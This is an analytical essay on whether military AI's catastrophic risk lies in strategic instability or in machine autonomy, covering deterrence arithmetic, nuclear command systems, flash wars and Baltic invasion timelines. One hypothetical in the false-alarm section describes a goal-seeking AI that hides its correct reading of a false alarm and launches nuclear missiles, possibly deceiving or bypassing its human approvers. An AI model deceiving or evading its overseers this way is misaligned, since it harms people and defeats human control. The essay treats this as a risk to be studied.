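# Strategic instability or machine autonomy: where the catastrophic risk of military AI lies

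## What the dispute is about and the terms it uses

Military artificial intelligence is software that armed forces use for work that once seemed to need a human mind, such as recognising a tank in a photograph, planning a supply route, steering a drone or recommending a target. Most of it does support work far from any battlefield. A smaller part bears on decisions about killing, and some of it is used near the systems that control nuclear weapons. Researchers disagree about what, if anything, could go catastrophically wrong with these uses. Some fear that AI could lead to war by making a government doubt that its nuclear forces would survive an attack, or by leaving it too little time to think, even if every machine worked as its builders intended. Others fear that the machines might come to pursue aims nobody gave them while having access to weapons. Still others think AI changes the danger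 little, or even lowers it.

### Deterrence and how it fails

Most of the terms come from nuclear strategy and can be explained with two invented enemy countries, Ardia and Belmar. Each has 100 nuclear missiles in underground silos, each missile carries three warheads, and each country knows where the other's silos are. Ardia does not attack Belmar because it expects Belmar to retaliate by destroying Ardian cities. This is deterrence, which means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect that it will fail or bring them more harm than benefit.

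The threat works only if Belmar can still carry it out after being attacked first. Suppose that two warheads reliably destroy one silo. Ardia then needs 200 warheads, the load of 67 missiles, to destroy Belmar's whole force, and it has 33 missiles left. Strategists call this counterforce, an attack on an opponent's weapons and command systems rather than its cities. Belmar therefore has no second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. Ardia has none either if Belmar moves first. In a crisis, each government has a reason to fire first and knows that the other has the same reason, which makes waiting look even worse. This can lead to a war that both governments would rather avoid.

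If each side also has two submarines at sea, each carrying 20 missiles, and neither side can find the other's, Ardia can still destroy the silos, but the other side will fire back 120 warheads. Ardia then gains nothing by striking first, a condition strategists call crisis stability. Missiles moved from place to place on trucks serve a similar purpose on land. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, describes mobile launchers and missile submarines as the most survivable parts of a second-strike force. Anything that made them easy to find would restore the reason to strike first, and whether AI can do that is one of the main points in dispute.

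Strategic stability is a wider idea. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, uses the term for a balance in which no country feels it has to start or escalate a war that it has not deliberately chosen. Ardia might still choose to fight for a Belmarian province, but strategic stability rules out a war that neither side wanted. It can weaken long before any crisis. If Ardia spends ten years on sensors that might one day find submarines, Belmar may build more missiles or prepare to fire its existing ones at shorter notice. Stability can also break down through inadvertent escalation, when one side crosses a line without knowing or meaning to. If Ardia, in a non-nuclear war, bombs a radio station that carries Belmar's orders to both its tanks and its missiles, Belmar may take this for the start of a nuclear attack.

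That radio station is part of Belmar's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people and systems that warn of attack, decide on nuclear use and transmit orders. American doctrine distinguishes the president's exercise of authority over nuclear operations (NC2) from the equipment, procedures and people used to exercise it (NC3). Shanahan, a retired US lieutenant general, thinks the distinction matters for AI because the equipment has no clear boundary. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and many ordinary sensors and networks feed into them or could. AI can therefore affect a nuclear decision through a conventional intelligence report, even if nobody has installed it in a nuclear system.

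NC3 also operates under time pressure. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) puts the traditional window for verifying an incoming strike and weighing a response at roughly 15 to 30 minutes. A state that plans to launch on warning, which means firing its missiles before the enemy's land, must decide within that window.

### Two senses of autonomy

People call a weapon autonomous in two different senses, and much of the argument about military AI is mistaken because people confuse them.

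Delegated autonomy means that a machine carries out a task, such as choosing a target, without a person approving each step. The machine doesn't need to be clever or have goals of its own. In a book chapter on military AI and global catastrophe, Maas, Matteucci and Cooke trace the practice back to the homing torpedoes of the Second World War, which steered towards the sound of a ship. For years, dozens of countries have let automatic guns defend their warships against missiles. The Soviet Union applied the idea to nuclear launch with Perimeter, a system that followed set rules and used no machine learning. Accounts differ, but Horowitz relates that in most of them Perimeter would look for signs of a nuclear attack and try to reach the General Staff. If no answer came, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that broadcast the order.

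The other sense concerns goals. A system has a goal, as the term is used here, if it steers towards some outcome and tries another route when the first is blocked. It need not be conscious or malicious. Misalignment is a mismatch between the goals an AI system acts on and those its makers or users intended. Mild forms of something like it are familiar. Maas and colleagues note that machine-learning systems often reach the target their designers set in ways the designers did not foresee, some of them hazardous. The worry is about the same fault in a system that can plan, and perhaps mislead the people watching it. Their own chapter leaves that worry aside and covers present and near-term weapons. They observe that research on catastrophic AI has, in turn, mostly ignored the military.

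A flash war, a conflict that escalates through interacting automated systems faster than people can intervene, shows why the distinction is worth keeping. Suppose Belmar's coastal guns fire on any drone that comes within ten kilometres, Ardia's drones attack whatever fires on them, and Belmar's missile batteries strike the base of any drone that attacks. Wind carries one Ardian drone across the line, and two minutes later an Ardian airbase is burning, although every machine has followed its rules. A flash war requires delegated autonomy, but not machines with goals of their own.

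### One false alarm, told three ways

In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, correctly judged that the warning was false and reported a malfunction. Suppose something similar happens to Belmar during a tense week. A satellite mistakes sunlight on high cloud for the launch of five missiles that would hit in twenty minutes.

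In one version, a person trusts the alert. Software labels the signals an attack, with 97 per cent confidence. The duty officer knows that radar has detected no missiles, and she has been trained to wait for radar. But the software has been right in every exercise, so she reports an attack. The president, with twelve minutes left, orders a launch. The officer has shown automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own evidence or training should prevail. The software was only a decision-support system, which sorts information or recommends actions while a person makes the decision.

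In a different arrangement, Belmar's leaders have authorised a computer to launch if the satellite reports missiles and the capital does not answer within eight minutes. They fear that a surprise attack would kill them before they could give an order. The satellite reports missiles while a power cut prevents the capital from answering, and the computer launches exactly as instructed.

Or suppose that an AI system runs the whole warning network and can transmit launch orders. Its makers trained it on simulated wars to keep Belmar's losses low, and it learned to destroy Ardia's missiles whenever it had the chance. It identifies the five signals as sunlight, but it withholds that finding and launches because the alarm gives it a chance to destroy the missiles.

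Each launch kills the same people, but the remedies differ. A better satellite would have prevented the launches by the trusting officer and the computer with standing orders. It would have done little to stop the system with a goal of its own, which had read the signals correctly. A rule that a person must approve every launch would have stopped the computer. It would not have prevented the officer's launch, since people had already approved it, and it would restrain the goal-seeking system only until that system could deceive or bypass the people approving launches.

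Many nuclear specialists worry most about cases like that of the trusting officer. Shanahan (2026), in *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, argues that the most consequential risks may come less from giving AI authority over nuclear weapons than from its effect on the speed of decisions and on what commanders believe to be true. He also worries about AI that increasingly acts in the world on people's behalf. A smaller, real case of misplaced trust came in the spring of 2026. According to *'More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons'* in The Western Journal, a partisan outlet citing the Department of War, an AI-assisted intelligence report wrongly flagged a Chinese ship as carrying components related to nuclear weapons, and US forces nearly boarded it. An analyst had apparently used a general-purpose chatbot to help write the report, and no machine involved had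 authority to act.

### What counts as a catastrophe

Maas and colleagues define a global catastrophe as an event, or a series of directly connected events, that kills at least one million people across at least several regions of the world within minutes to several years. They chose one million as a midpoint between the death tolls in an earlier definition by Bostrom and Cirkovic, under which 10,000 deaths might not qualify but 10 million deaths, or 10 trillion dollars of economic loss, would.

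The million-death threshold is high for weapons. The bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki together killed at least 214,000 people, well short of it. A swarm of small armed drones that killed 100,000 people in a city would also fall short. A war that killed two million people inside one country would meet the death threshold but not the geographic requirement, which seems slightly odd, though any threshold will produce some odd results. Maas and colleagues conclude that autonomous weapons alone are unlikely to cause a global catastrophe in the near term, and that AI in and around nuclear forces has a much higher potential to do so.

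A nuclear war could kill more than a million people in an afternoon and still leave most of humanity alive, whereas people who fear misaligned AI often have human extinction in mind. Someone can therefore consistently believe that a war caused by strategic instability is the more likely catastrophe and that one caused by machines with their own goals would be worse. Part of the dispute over which danger is the "main" one is a disagreement about how much extra weight extinction deserves.

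### Military AI at the end of 2026

AI is now an established part of conventional war. Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*, a survey by a Harvard study group, describes Project Maven, which the Pentagon set up in 2017 to recognise targets in surveillance data, and Israel's Lavender and Gospel, which process images and intercepted messages for targeting. Ukraine combined commercial satellite pictures with classified intelligence to find Russian troops around Kherson. In the 2026 war with Iran, American and Israeli forces used AI to analyse intelligence and select targets, and AI Frontiers reports that US forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks. Agahi's *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (2026) recounts an American strike that hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people. According to War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom's Military AI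 Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026), an algorithm reportedly picked the target, allegedly from outdated data, and the people checking it missed the error. Whether these wars also show AI driving escalation is a separate question.

Weapons that find and attack a target without human involvement are less well documented. The same War on the Rocks article reports that in July 2026 a fully autonomous Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians, reportedly the first documented case of its kind in that war. Pentagon policy requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which leaves open what level is appropriate. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher, told a congressional commission in September that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," according to Military Times' *AI military targeting may move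 faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026).

Nuclear systems have changed much less, as far as outsiders can tell. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) judged in June that AI in nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office functions, though work continued in areas such as NC3 cybersecurity. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that he saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures. He thought AI was almost certain to enter neighbouring systems, and the Pentagon is now seeking software of that kind. In *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* (2026), a call for proposals that closed in September, the Defense Innovation Unit asked companies to propose software that would merge satellite, radar and intelligence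 data on missile threats within five seconds and pass the results to analysts or straight to automated command systems. Agahi, writing in November, still describes American early warning as semi-automated, with human operators interpreting the incoming data.

Daryl Kimball gives a more alarming account in the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), in which the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are all racing to bring AI into nuclear command. The specific projects above are peripheral to nuclear command, which fits Scharre and Depp's account better, but secrecy makes this weak evidence. AI Frontiers cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions, though a secret programme would be unlikely to advertise for bids.

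China and the United States agreed in November 2024 that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and India told the United Nations in October 2026 that humans should take that decision. Kimball calls the principle necessary but insufficient, because states have not agreed on definitions or on a way to hold one another to it. Even if every state followed it, the principle would rule out letting a computer launch nuclear weapons under standing orders, but it would not reduce the risk that an officer decides to launch them because she trusts what is on her screen.

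### The three views

The instability view is that military AI's main catastrophic risk comes from its effects on deterrence, crises and the speed of war, even if every machine does what its builders intended. The machine-goals view is that the main catastrophic risk comes from AI systems that pursue goals their makers and users did not intend, and that armed forces increase this risk by adding weapons, secrecy and pressure to hurry. The sceptical view is that military AI will change the risk of catastrophe little, or may lower it. The journalist Joshua Keating gave a version of this view on the Lawfare podcast when he said that, where AI is combined with nuclear weapons, the weapons are the bigger worry.

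## The case for strategic instability as the main danger

People who hold the instability view usually begin by setting superintelligence aside. Elsa Kania, an analyst of the Chinese military, made an early version of the argument in *Great Power Competition and the AI Revolution* (2017). She called superintelligence a relatively distant possibility and thought that AI's limits would cause trouble sooner than its power would. For example, an algorithm might misidentify something in a satellite picture, or a translation program might garble a vital piece of intelligence, and the mistake could reach a commander who has to act on it. Her argument about AI's limits doesn't depend on her guess about superintelligence, which is now nine years old. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, make a similar claim about current systems. They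 think these systems could bring on a nuclear war by amplifying people's blind spots, speeding up escalation and overwhelming leaders with information.

Other versions of the view would apply even if the machines made no mistakes. GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills* summarises a talk that attributed the effect of autonomous weapons on deterrence to faster operations and less human control over choices in battle. Bracken (2026), in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, expects the next 15 years to become more dangerous whatever policy any one country follows, partly because military AI will unavoidably spill over into nuclear forces. Peter W. Singer, a writer on war and technology, argues in his essay for AI Frontiers that AI is making people more likely to start a nuclear war, though it won't start one itself.

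These authors differ in emphasis, but most of their arguments follow the same four steps. Rivals adopt AI because they expect it to let them act faster. Faster war leaves less time to check a warning or consult anyone. If governments fear losing before they can decide how to respond, they prepare to launch on warning or authorise others in advance to launch. When forces are kept ready in this way, an error can start a war.

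### Why rivals would speed up, and what it costs them

Paul Scharre led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he quoted a question from Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence: if competitors "go to Terminators" and their decisions are bad but faster, how would the United States respond? Fear of being too slow against the other side's machines is enough to make each side deploy its own, even if it doesn't trust them. NTI's *Risky Business* reports Horowitz's point that fighting at machine speed may make a country lose sooner as well as win sooner.

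This first step is already true in a few places, such as cyber operations and the automatic guns on warships, where a crew can't react to an incoming missile in time. Kania noted that the Pentagon's 2012 rule on human judgement over the use of force didn't apply to cyber operations. The claim is much more speculative for whole wars. Scharre thinks it might take several decades for fighting along an entire front to become too fast for people to keep up, and he reports a strong belief among American officers that humans should stay involved.

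Singer adds that AI makes rivals feel insecure in a way that older arms races did not. Britain launched 29 capital ships between 1908 and 1912 and Germany 17, yet Germany's smaller fleet remained a threat throughout the First World War. China has deterred the United States with about 16 per cent as many warheads. But political leaders seem to see AI as a race in which second place is worth nothing. They also can't count a rival's algorithms as they could count battleships. In the 1950s Americans believed in a "bomber gap" and then a "missile gap", both imaginary, even though bombers and missiles are much easier to count than software is to assess. Such fears can sustain an arms race, although most of this evidence shows what leaders fear rather than what AI can do.

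The loss of time is harder to establish. Singer's main example is the hypersonic glide weapon, a missile that manoeuvres on its way to the target. He says it cuts the time for a decision to less than ten minutes. It does this by evading sensors so that the defender detects it late, not by flying much faster than an ordinary long-range missile. Singer's claim seems overstated for a state with infrared satellites, which can still detect the rocket's launch. Such a state loses most of the time in which ground radar could confirm the satellite's report. Scharre accepts that automation might also give leaders more time to think, by processing warnings faster and making them more reliable. So the second step holds only if AI speeds up attacks, or the events leading to them, more than it speeds up their detection and analysis.

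### The arithmetic of striking first

The third and fourth steps depend on how a frightened government compares acting with waiting. A small calculation with invented numbers illustrates this comparison, with losses measured in arbitrary units.

Suppose that Ardia expects to lose F if it strikes first, because some of Belmar's missiles will survive and hit back. It expects to lose S if Belmar strikes first. If both hold back, neither loses anything. Let p be the chance, in Ardia's judgement, that Belmar is about to attack. Striking costs F whatever Belmar was planning. Waiting costs S with probability p and otherwise nothing, which averages p × S. Striking first therefore looks better once

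p > F/S.

With F = 40 and S = 50, the threshold is 0.8. Striking first saves Ardia little, so it would have to be 80% sure that an attack was coming before it struck. If both countries then get sensors that can find most of the other's missiles, few missiles will survive to hit back at whoever strikes first, so F drops to 10. Being struck first also becomes worse, so S rises to 60. The threshold falls to 10/60, which means Ardia would need to see only a one-in-six chance of an attack to strike first.

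The two thresholds also affect each other, because Belmar is making the same calculation. Suppose Ardia doesn't know how likely Belmar thinks an Ardian attack is, and treats any estimate between 0 and 0.5 as equally likely. If Belmar's threshold is 0.8, no estimate in that range would make it attack, so Ardia can set p at zero. If Belmar's threshold is 0.17, two-thirds of the range lies above it. Ardia then has to set p at about 0.67, four times its own threshold, so it strikes. Neither government has become more hostile, and the only fear that has grown is that the other side will attack because it is afraid.

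A one-sided advantage can also be dangerous, even to the side that holds it. Suppose only Ardia gets the new sensors. It would lose 10 by striking first and 50 by being struck, so its threshold is 0.2. Belmar, equally unsure how frightened Ardia is, now puts the chance of an Ardian attack at 0.6. Belmar would still lose 40 by striking first, but it would now lose 80 if Ardia struck first, so its threshold is 0.5. Because 0.6 is above that threshold, Ardia's sensors have given the weaker country a reason to attack.

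The threshold also determines how a government responds to a false alarm. On a tense night Belmar thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that Ardia will attack. Its satellites would catch any real attack, but they also raise a false alarm on 1 per cent of quiet nights. When the alarm sounds, a real attack and a false alarm are about equally likely, so p jumps from 0.01 to 0.5. Belmar would wait if its threshold were 0.8 but fire if it were 0.17. If it had ten more minutes, it could check a separate radar that is wrong one time in a hundred. If that radar showed nothing, p would fall back to about 0.01. The worry about speed is that Belmar might not have those ten minutes.

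The real false alarm of 1983 was fairly similar. Scharre recounts that Stanislav Petrov later put the odds that the attack was genuine at 50/50. Petrov called the radar stations, which had detected nothing, and he thought an attack with only five missiles made no strategic sense.

The calculation assumes that a leader would accept a sure loss of 10, which might mean several cities, to avoid a one-in-six chance of losing 60. Many leaders would surely rather hold back and take that chance. It also leaves out horror at starting a nuclear war, which works like an addition to F and raises the threshold. That horror may be one reason why no false alarm has led to a launch. The calculation makes the danger depend almost entirely on the gap between F and S. If both sides keep forces that can survive an attack, going first gains almost nothing, and extra speed matters much less. Horowitz similarly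 says in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that the effect of AI on stability depends fundamentally on second-strike capabilities. Bracken expects AI to make it possible to track and destroy targets that survive by moving, such as submarines and many missiles. If he is wrong, this part of the instability view is much weaker.

### Launch on warning and orders given in advance

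A government that fears losing its missiles can plan to launch them on warning of an attack instead of striking by surprise. According to Scharre, Russia and the United States have both built arsenals that should be able to retaliate after a first strike, but a large strike would still badly weaken either country, so each has a reason to fire its land-based missiles before they are destroyed in their silos.

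Launch-on-warning policies make the quality and timing of a single warning very important, and nuclear states differ in how far they rely on them. Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer compared these states in a 2025 analysis for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. Russia and the United States keep deployed forces ready to launch within minutes. France has no launch-on-warning policy or capability. China and India typically store warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime, so a launch would take longer and leave more time to discover a mistake. Only some of the danger therefore comes from AI, since the same faulty software would be far more dangerous in a state ready to fire within minutes than in one that has to fetch its warheads first. In his editorial for the Arms Control Association, Daryl Kimball accordingly recommends that nuclear states move away from plans for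 prompt retaliation.

A leader who expects to be killed or cut off before deciding can delegate the decision in advance. President Eisenhower gave some American commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons if an attack prevented them from reaching him. The Soviet Perimeter system automated part of this process.

Accounts differ on how much of the launch process Perimeter automates. Maas and colleagues describe it as a semi-automatic system with a small number of human operators, which the leadership would switch on during a crisis. Other accounts say it completes the launch with nobody involved. If officers in a bunker had to take the last step, Perimeter is a precedent for leaving the decision to junior people acting on a machine's signal that everyone above them is dead; otherwise, it is a precedent for a machine that launches. Soviet and Russian secrecy has made this hard to settle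 from outside.

Even the milder version is awkward for Singer, who thinks no government will let a machine decide to launch nuclear weapons. He says leaders are too confident in their own judgement to give up the most important decision of their lives. A reader replied below the essay that Perimeter is a clear precedent for automating retaliation, as opposed to a first strike. The reader seems right to separate the two, because a leader who orders a first strike is alive and can choose, whereas Perimeter was for a leader who expected to be dead and so gave up nothing by delegating. Singer's point about self-confidence therefore applies well to a first strike but hardly at all to retaliation.

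Perimeter also has a respectable argument in its favour. A leader who is sure that retaliation will follow his death doesn't need to launch on warning. He can wait out a doubtful alarm, and the extra minutes might prevent a nuclear war. If the enemy knows about the system, it also has less reason to try killing the leadership first. But the Soviet Union lost this second benefit by keeping Perimeter secret through the Cold War, and the first came with the risk of a new kind of accident, in which false signs of an attack coincide with a communications failure.

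According to NTI, Horowitz expects that the less secure countries believe their second strike to be, the more likely they are to use autonomous systems in their nuclear forces. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* (2026), a discussion with two former US officials, concludes that Russia needs an automated chain of command but the United States doesn't. Judging by Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation, American hawks aren't pressing for one either. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* (2026), he wants the Pentagon to use language models to study how conflicts escalate, but he thinks the risks of reducing human involvement in launch decisions probably outweigh the benefits. If Horowitz is right, the states most tempted to automate would also be the most afraid in a crisis, and a false alarm would have the worst consequences for them.

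### Flash war and the flash crash

Scharre's best-known argument compares war with the stock market. On 6 May 2010 a fund sold a very large number of futures contracts using a computer program set to match its pace to the volume of trading and ignore the price. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and began selling them to one another, which raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. At its lowest the Dow Jones index was down nearly 1,000 points on the day, about 9 per cent. Most of the fall took only minutes, and the index recovered most of the loss within half an hour. The programs had mostly followed their owners' instructions. The crash came from their interaction, which no owner had planned or could have tested alone.

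Scharre fears a flash war could start in the same way. Rival armed forces don't share their software, so neither side can test beforehand how their systems will interact. He also thinks people handle vague orders better than machines do. A commander can tell soldiers to defend themselves but not to start a war, and trust them to work out what that means when a patrol boat comes too close. He is unsure whether an AI system would understand the consequences as soldiers would.

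A market crash is easier to stop and undo than a military clash. In 2010 an automatic five-second pause on the Chicago futures exchange stopped the slide, and prices steadied when trading resumed. Exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices. Nobody can undo the sinking of a ship, and Scharre says there is no good way to call a timeout in warfare. Kania proposed that the great powers explore "circuit breakers" for unintended clashes, and Kimball wants technical talks on automated "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled steps towards nuclear escalation. But an exchange can halt all its traders at once, while a state's circuit breaker restrains only its own forces. A state may well judge it worthwhile to limit how many shots a battery can fire without approval, or how far a drone may pursue, but an opponent who discovers the limit can exploit it.

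In other ways, mistakes are easier to contain in war than in the market. A trading program can act thousands of times a second, whereas a drone needs minutes or hours to reach its target and a missile battery runs out of missiles. Cyber operations are the exception, since they can move about as fast as trades. A missile battery that stops firing also usually leaves the situation calmer, whereas in 2010 many traders' systems switched themselves off when prices moved too fast, which removed buyers and deepened the fall.

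In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, Johnson (2025) imagines a flash war that turns nuclear. In 2030 a Taiwanese patrol boat collides with a Chinese autonomous vessel. China's AI systems classify the collision as a provocation and recommend sending drones and readying missile defences. Taiwan's systems classify this as aggression and automatically deploy coastal missile batteries. Each side's software misclassifies the other's routine movements as preparations to attack, and the people in charge can't keep up with the recommendations. Within 48 hours there is a limited nuclear exchange.

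As fiction, the scenario can show how a war might start but not how likely one is. It unfolds over two days, which is slower than machine speed and long enough for presidents to telephone each other, so Johnson has to suppose that both governments let diplomacy lapse. A flash war seems more likely to lead to a nuclear one indirectly. The machines might fight for only ten minutes, but kill sailors and set fire to a radar also used to detect nuclear missiles. Each government would then have to decide what the other side meant by the attack, and people would manage that crisis at human speed. In this version the flash war could be dangerous even if it were short and contained, and a person would still give the order to use nuclear weapons.

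### Other routes from AI to nuclear use

AI could also do harm through mechanisms other than speed, and outside the nuclear forces themselves. Maas and colleagues set out six routes to nuclear escalation. They separate intentional escalation, in which a state escalates because it sees an advantage, from three kinds that nobody properly chose. Inadvertent escalation rests on wrong information. Accidental escalation happens without a deliberate and properly informed decision to launch. In catalytic escalation, a third party tricks or provokes two others into war.

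| Route | How it could lead to nuclear use | Would a person still decide to launch? |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous decisions | AI authorises a launch, or composes target lists that nobody checks | Not necessarily |
| Human decisions under pressure | AI quickens the conflict, or leaders believe that it will, and they act in haste | Yes |
| AI in neighbouring systems | A fault spreads from a power grid, an intelligence network or a transport system into nuclear forces | Usually |
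| Polluted information | Fakes and distorted reports mislead leaders, perhaps because a third party planted them | Yes |
| AI-enabled cyberattack | An intruder disrupts nuclear command, or a victim mistakes an attack on ordinary systems for one on its nuclear forces | Usually, though an intruder might cause an unauthorised launch |
| Wider effects on stability | Drones track submarines or loiter near nuclear bases, and a state fears for its deterrent | Yes |

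Only the first route requires anyone to give AI part of the nuclear decision, and Maas and colleagues found few states seriously interested in doing so. A promise to keep a human in charge of launch mainly addresses this route. The second route is possible even if the AI doesn't exist, as long as the other side believes it does. None of the six routes requires a machine with goals of its own.

Chernavskikh and Palayer look more closely at AI outside nuclear systems. Such AI matters to nuclear risk because conventional and nuclear forces share equipment. Russia's Iskander launcher can fire missiles with either kind of warhead, and American early-warning satellites watch for both nuclear and non-nuclear attacks. An AI-assisted cyberattack on one of those satellites during a conventional war could therefore provoke a nuclear response.

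One of their two main concerns is decision support. Software can sort information, predict events or recommend actions, and all three can push a leader towards escalation. Prediction is perhaps the most dangerous. A program may be very good at predicting where a ballistic missile will land, because physics determines that, but bad at predicting whether the enemy intends to fire one. A leader who has seen it succeed at the first task may trust it with the second. Chernavskikh and Palayer expect AI to erode the conditions people need to exercise judgement, more than they expect it to remove people from the process. Kimball gives the example of a commander under pressure who picks from an algorithm's list of options when the best one isn't on it. Experiments on whether people defer to machines in this way have produced mixed results.

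Their other concern is autonomy in conventional weapons capable of counterforce. A state that thinks such weapons could find and destroy its nuclear forces may decide in a crisis to use those forces first, and the state that has the weapons may grow bolder for the same reason. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* (2026) connects this with "left of launch", the American idea of stopping an enemy missile before it leaves the ground. This depends on predicting the launch, so a false prediction would lead to an unprovoked attack on another state's nuclear weapons.

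Recent wars have tested the idea that a conventional strike on nuclear forces quickly brings nuclear retaliation. Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones against Russian strategic bomber bases and an early-warning radar, and Kimball writes that India attacked nuclear-related infrastructure in its 2025 war with Pakistan. Neither Russia nor Pakistan responded with nuclear weapons. This is evidence against the idea, though it comes from very few cases. The attacks on Russia also left most of its huge arsenal untouched, so Moscow had no need to use its weapons before losing them. The effect on military policy is slower but easier to see. Russia's revised nuclear doctrine of 2024 includes drones among the aerial attacks that might lead it to use nuclear weapons, and Chernavskikh and Palayer connect this with Russia's concern about drone incursions.

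They don't think AI will soon make it possible to disarm the largest nuclear powers. Destroying silos, submarines and airbases across a large country takes many weapons, however good the software is, and they expect the main retaliatory forces of technologically advanced states to survive in the near term. Smaller and less varied arsenals, such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea, are more exposed. India and Pakistan are also neighbours, so missiles would arrive sooner and leaders would have less time to decide. China has more options for responding, and Chernavskikh and Palayer think its nuclear build-up is probably due in part to worry about American conventional weapons, which China expects to become increasingly autonomous.

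## Whether slow-to-respond democracies are the most exposed

A state might be exposed to a fast, AI-assisted attack because its arsenal is small. Some writers think democracies might also be exposed, because their governments take a long time to decide on war.

1. A democracy has to deliberate before it fights. It often needs its legislature's consent, and it usually wants its allies' agreement too.
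2. AI speeds up attack, so an aggressor can take what it wants before the democracy has finished deciding.
3. A response that would come too late to help is hard to believe in, so the threat of it deters less.
4. The democracy must therefore authorise people or machines to respond in advance, or accept that it will sometimes lose before it has decided.

Each of the four steps has defenders, though no single author seems to defend them all. Lin-Greenberg (2020), in *Allies and Artificial Intelligence*, comes closest to defending the first two, arguing that faster combat may leave leaders too little time for the negotiation and compromise that alliances depend on. Valášek (2017), in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Disrupt Alliances*, argues that an enemy can also prolong the consultation. A realistic fake video of an allied leader criticising the war, released as enemy troops advance, might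 confuse the allies until the enemy's gains were irreversible.

In *The Lawful Losers?*, Eisenmann (2025), an officer in Germany's cyber command, defends something like the third step. He thinks legal oversight slows democracies' responses and so weakens deterrence, but he writes only about cyberattacks and only about the United States, Britain and Germany. The fourth step appears in an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief (2026), which describes human review as both a safeguard and a structural disadvantage against an opponent that lets machines decide. The piece doesn't recommend full autonomy, since nobody has yet gathered the evidence to justify trusting such systems.

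Delegating to machines would also be unpopular in some of the countries that might need it. Lin-Greenberg cites a survey in which 74 per cent of South Koreans and 72 per cent of Germans opposed lethal autonomous weapons, compared with 52 per cent of Americans. Valášek expects autocracies to have fewer qualms, because they worry less about public reaction when a machine kills the wrong people.

### Sixty hours to Tallinn

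The standard example of a fast seizure is a Russian invasion of the Baltic states. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, ran a series of war games on it in 2014 and 2015. Shlapak and Johnson report in *Reinforcing Deterrence on NATO's Eastern Flank* that the Russian side never needed more than 60 hours to reach the outskirts of Tallinn and Riga. Small Wars Journal (2016) gives the range as 36 to 60 hours.

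The timeline below is invented except for two times. The invader needs 60 hours, as in the slowest game. The allies need 24 hours to agree that an attack on one is an attack on all, about as long as NATO took after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

| Hours | The invader | The alliance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Missiles hit bridges and radars, and armoured columns enter Estonia | Allied troops already there fire back, and duty officers wake their ministers |
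| 6 | Columns drive around the first defended towns | Ambassadors meet in Brussels |
| 12 | A fake video shows an allied leader calling the war pointless | Two governments ask whether it is real |
| 24 | Columns are nearly halfway to Tallinn | The allies agree to treat the invasion as an attack on all of them |
| 48 | Columns approach the capital | Parliaments debate sending more troops |
| 60 | Troops reach the outskirts, and their government threatens nuclear war if anyone intervenes | The last parliament votes yes, and the first reinforcements start loading |

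If AI improved the invader's planning and targeting so much that the advance took only 30 hours, the parliaments would have no time to debate. The allies would still reach their joint decision in time, but it wouldn't save Tallinn, because the reinforcements would be in the wrong place even if every parliament had voted yes in the first hour. The problem is also older than military AI, since the war games pitted ordinary armies of a decade ago against each other. Software can shorten the planning of an advance much more than the drive itself.

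Shlapak and Johnson proposed stationing forces there beforehand. They estimated that about seven brigades, including three heavy armoured brigades, might prevent such a rapid defeat if they had air and artillery support and were ready when the fighting began. Troops who are already there can defend themselves without a new vote in their home parliament. Britain leads NATO's force in Estonia, so an invader would probably have to kill British soldiers on the first day, and it's hard to imagine Parliament then staying out of the war. Stationing troops does delegate a decision in advance, which a democracy must do according to the fourth step, but it delegates only conventional self-defence, and it leaves that to people rather than machines.

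The estimate was controversial. Michael Kofman, an analyst of the Russian military, criticised the study at length, and Mueller, Shlapak and colleagues replied with *In Defense of a Wargame* (2016). Russia's failure to take Kyiv in 2022 also shows that an attempt at a quick seizure can go badly wrong in a real war.

The second step is much stronger in cyberspace. The Cipher Brief cites an industry tracker of the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first observed attack that exploits it. That average fell below a year in about 2021, below a month in 2025, and below a week and then a day in 2026. No legislature can debate anything that fast, but it doesn't normally need to. The urgent response is to repair the software, and a government can let a machine do that without letting it kill anyone. Retaliation doesn't have to come within the hour, and that includes the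 conventional strikes that Eisenmann himself wants democracies to keep available as a response to cyberattacks.

AI can also give a democracy more time to decide. Flournoy (2023) says in *AI Is Already at War* that AI helped American intelligence analysts predict Russia's invasion of Ukraine months in advance. Governments that believe such a warning can debate their response before the attack.

### Whether a late response deters

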